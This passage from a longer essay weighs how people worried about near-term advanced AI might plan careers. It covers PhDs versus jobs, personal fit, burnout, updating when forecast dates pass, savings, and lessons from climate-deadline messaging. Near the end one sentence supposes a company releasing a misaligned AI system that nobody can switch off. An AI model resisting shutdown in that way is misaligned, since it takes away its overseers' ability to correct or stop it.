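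The calculation for the master's degree can be adapted to a PhD that runs from autumn 2027 to autumn 2032. If the benefits last for the rest of the student's career and the importance of decisions is spread evenly within each period, the PhD has to make the student about 50% more effective on Greenblatt's split, or about 130% more effective with Levin's multipliers, to make up for the time away from a job. But PhD students also do research. If that research does half as much good as the job would have done, the required gains fall to 25% and 66%.

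Some PhDs could meet those standards. A student who wants to lead a research group needs years of practice at choosing problems, and a good supervisor may teach this better than a job where someone else sets the tasks. A student who wants to be an engineer on a safety team, or to work in policy, could probably learn more on the job.

The research may also do less than half as much good as the job. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, an account by someone who left a PhD, describes regularly dropping ideas for experiments for lack of computing power. This problem is worse if the deadline is near, because the most useful experiments then probably involve the largest models. Before accepting an offer, the student should find out how much computing power the group has and whether it can study such models at all.

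Quitting a PhD is much easier than getting into one, since applications usually take most of a year. This gives the student a reason to accept a place and leave if something better comes up. Working for a year first would also be informative, if the university will hold the place.

People can sometimes move into AI work much faster than they expect. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes an engineer who, in summer 2023, expected to need a few years to build skills and contacts. The engineer found a job in AI policy three months after leaving software, but cautions that this might not work for anyone else.

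Todd recommends a similar approach. A newcomer takes a short course on the main risks and the organisations working on them, then talks to as many people at those organisations as possible. The newcomer might ask them what to do over the next three months to have the best chance of being hired. The newcomer also completes a small project to show employers, and applies for jobs and for fellowships lasting three months to two years.

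Many of these jobs attract a lot of applicants for each place. Todd suggests that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, such as at a startup or in government. Applying takes much less time than a degree, and the student can learn what employers think is missing. If three employers say they would have hired the student if they had a PhD, that is much better evidence for doing one than a general forecast about AI.

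People can also choose work outside research and policy. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations it considers impactful, many said they lacked people to manage staff, run finances and hire. An experienced office manager might therefore be useful within weeks, while a new machine-learning student might need years.

### Fit, exhaustion and the fear that it is too late

All these calculations assume that the person would be equally good at each option. Todd's framework for comparing jobs treats personal fit as a separate factor, alongside impact, career capital, job satisfaction and what the person would learn about which work suits them. Extending the horizon from five years to ten turns Todd's one-year course from a 4% loss into an 8% gain. But a person could easily be twice as productive in one job as in another, so fit can matter far more than a moderate change in the forecast.

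People can misjudge their fit for work, especially before they have tried it. Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and was most interested in continuing with it. She tried evidence-based policy instead, then moved into AI ethics and policy, and eventually led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Todd says she now finds the field very interesting. The student could learn more from a short trial than from another month of reflection.

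A near deadline also tempts people to work too hard. Suppose that longer hours add 20% to someone's output for two years, a gain of 0.4 years of work, but carry a risk of a breakdown that would make them lose a full year of work afterwards. If they could still influence outcomes after those two years, the extra hours are worth it only when that risk is below 40%. Someone certain that their influence would end by then could ignore the later loss of work, but nobody has good grounds to be certain of that. People who expect the most important months to come in 2029 also have reason to protect their health until then.

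Other people fear that nothing they do will help. Qureshi raised this with Todd on behalf of a listener who might prefer to spend the remaining time on things they enjoy. Todd agreed that the situation is frightening and that people might not be able to handle it, but thought it best to focus on what one can change. He feels less stressed when he thinks he is doing his part.

The chance that it is already too late to affect the outcome reduces the value of every plan by the same proportion. If that chance is 80%, the PhD and the job are each worth a fifth of what they would otherwise be, but their ranking stays the same. The chance does affect how much of their own happiness a person should give up for either. Someone who thinks success is very unlikely can reasonably take a job they like, live near their family and give what they can.

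People can donate without changing careers. According to Todd, METR had about 30 promising projects in the spring of 2026 but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. He also thinks anyone can help build political support for a pause of perhaps a year or two if AI begins to speed up its own development.

### Planning for a wrong date

A person who keeps expecting AGI in five years can make the same mistake for decades. Each year they turn down Todd's one-year course, which seems right at the time because the four remaining years would yield 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of work, less than the 5 they would do without it. If AGI hasn't arrived after 20 years, they have done 20 years' worth of work, while somebody who took the course at the start has done 19 × 1.2 = 22.8.

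To avoid this, people can update their estimates when a predicted date passes without the event. Suppose the student gives Todd's fast scenario a 40% chance, the middle one 40% and the slow one 20%. The chance that AI research is still not automated at the end of 2029 might be 10% in the fast scenario, 90% in the middle one and 100% in the slow one. If it is still not automated by then, the chance of the fast scenario falls to 7%, while the middle one rises to 60% and the slow one to 33%. Long training would then look much better than it does today.

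Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later and then earlier again within a year, so a student who changed plans after every update would never finish anything. It would be better to decide in advance which events are important enough to reopen the decision. Some examples are:

| Event | What the student should reconsider |
|---|---|
| An outside evaluator finds that AI does nearly all of a company's research | Whether to leave the PhD for work that helps within months |
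| AI can do the student's own research better and more cheaply | Whether to change topic, or move to work that depends on trust between people |
| The United States and China begin enforcing limits on AI development | Whether longer training is now worthwhile |
| 2029 ends without automated AI research | Whether the plan relies too heavily on the fast scenario |
| An organisation offers an unusually good job | Whether the university would grant a leave of absence |

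The student should also schedule a regular review, perhaps once a year, because some of the most important signs may not be public for months, as METR's review of Anthropic suggests.

Savings make it easier to act on such a review. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told an interviewer in October 2026 that he no longer saves for retirement. Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, attributes this to Soares's certainty that AI will cause an apocalypse. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) reports that he thinks AI could wipe out humanity within a decade.

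Todd also thinks people needn't worry much about which jobs will exist in 40 years, because by then either a catastrophe will have happened or society will probably be rich enough to meet everyone's needs. But he overlooks his own slow scenario, in which progress stalls for decades and somebody who is 30 today may need an ordinary pension. Even in a very rich society, people without savings would depend on others being willing to share.

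Someone confident in short timelines can reasonably save less for old age, but they still need money for the next few years. An engineer who wants to spend three months looking for policy work has to pay rent, and a lab researcher with six months' expenses in the bank can afford to resign over a decision they think is dangerous. Keeping a professional licence up to date or staying in touch with a former employer can also make it easier to leave a job.

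A wrong date can damage a reputation as well as a plan. Ord warns in the essay for Forethought that when a forecaster names a single year, most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. If the year passes without the event, they may dismiss the forecaster and everyone associated with that view. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

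Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who names their median year has a 50% chance of seeing it pass without the event. If they instead name the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving, which Delaney suggests planning around, that chance rises to 70%. Such a date can be useful for planning even though announcing it could badly damage the forecaster's credibility. Ord advises people to avoid saying things now that would discredit them if AI took a long time.

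A junior official who tells a minister that AI will transform the world by 2028 may get more attention this year. But if that doesn't happen, the official will find it harder to get a meeting in 2030, when the advice might matter more. The official could instead say that there is a serious chance of this by 2028 and that the government isn't ready for it. That would still be true if 2028 turned out to be uneventful.

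### What happened with climate deadlines

Climate campaigners have more experience with deadlines. In 2017, prominent figures in climate policy argued in the *Nature* essay "Three years to safeguard our climate" that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) pointed out that the three years ran out that summer and people had to decide what to say next.

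A more famous deadline came from a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The report said that warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. Headline writers turned this into twelve years to avoid catastrophe. They used the early end of a 22-year range and treated the date when the temperature would pass a threshold as the date when action would become useless.

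Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, explain how this happened. Governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" climate change and later expressed that goal as a temperature limit. Scientists converted the limit into a budget of carbon dioxide the world could still emit, and then into the years left before the budget ran out. Years are much easier to grasp than tonnes. Asayama and colleagues grant that the deadline may have increased the sense of urgency, and point to the youth climate movement, but they think it could do several kinds of harm.

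The most obvious risk of setting a climate deadline is that people stop listening when the predicted disaster doesn't arrive on time. A countdown also suggests that disaster will strike suddenly when it ends, whereas most damage from warming is likely to be gradual or intermittent. Someone who expects sudden disaster may give up once the date has passed, even though every further tenth of a degree still matters. If human influence over AI fades gradually, as Davis expects, naming a final year for AI safety could cause the same needless despair.

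Another danger is that governments try to extend the deadline without solving the problem. They could redefine success, for example by letting the temperature exceed the limit temporarily and promising to lower it later. Or they could reflect sunlight back into space, which would cool the planet quickly but leave the carbon dioxide in the air. Asayama and colleagues compare this to borrowing time, because somebody still has to solve the problem later. A pause in AI development could have a similar problem if companies kept building data centres during the pause and nobody used the extra years to make AI safer.

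Deadlines also narrow attention. Officials may choose whatever policy meets the target and neglect whether it is fair or can last. Leaders could use the language of emergency to justify authoritarian rule. Warnings about a deadline may appeal mainly to people already worried, while others find them alarmist and become harder to persuade. In AI policy, a government that believed it had two years left might hand sweeping powers to a few officials and so increase the danger of entrenched power.

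Asayama and colleagues argue that these harms are likely but don't measure how often they occur, so their essay can't show that climate deadlines did more harm than good. AI may also come closer than the climate to having a real point of no return. If a company releases a misaligned system that nobody can switch off, there will be no later chance to stop it. A warning without a date might then leave people waiting for a clearer one.

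They advised the IPCC to say publicly that the twelve-year deadline misrepresented its report, even if this brought accusations of being political, because silence looked like agreement. AI forecasters are in much the same position when their earliest plausible year becomes a headline, and they will be more believable if they correct the headline before that year is over.
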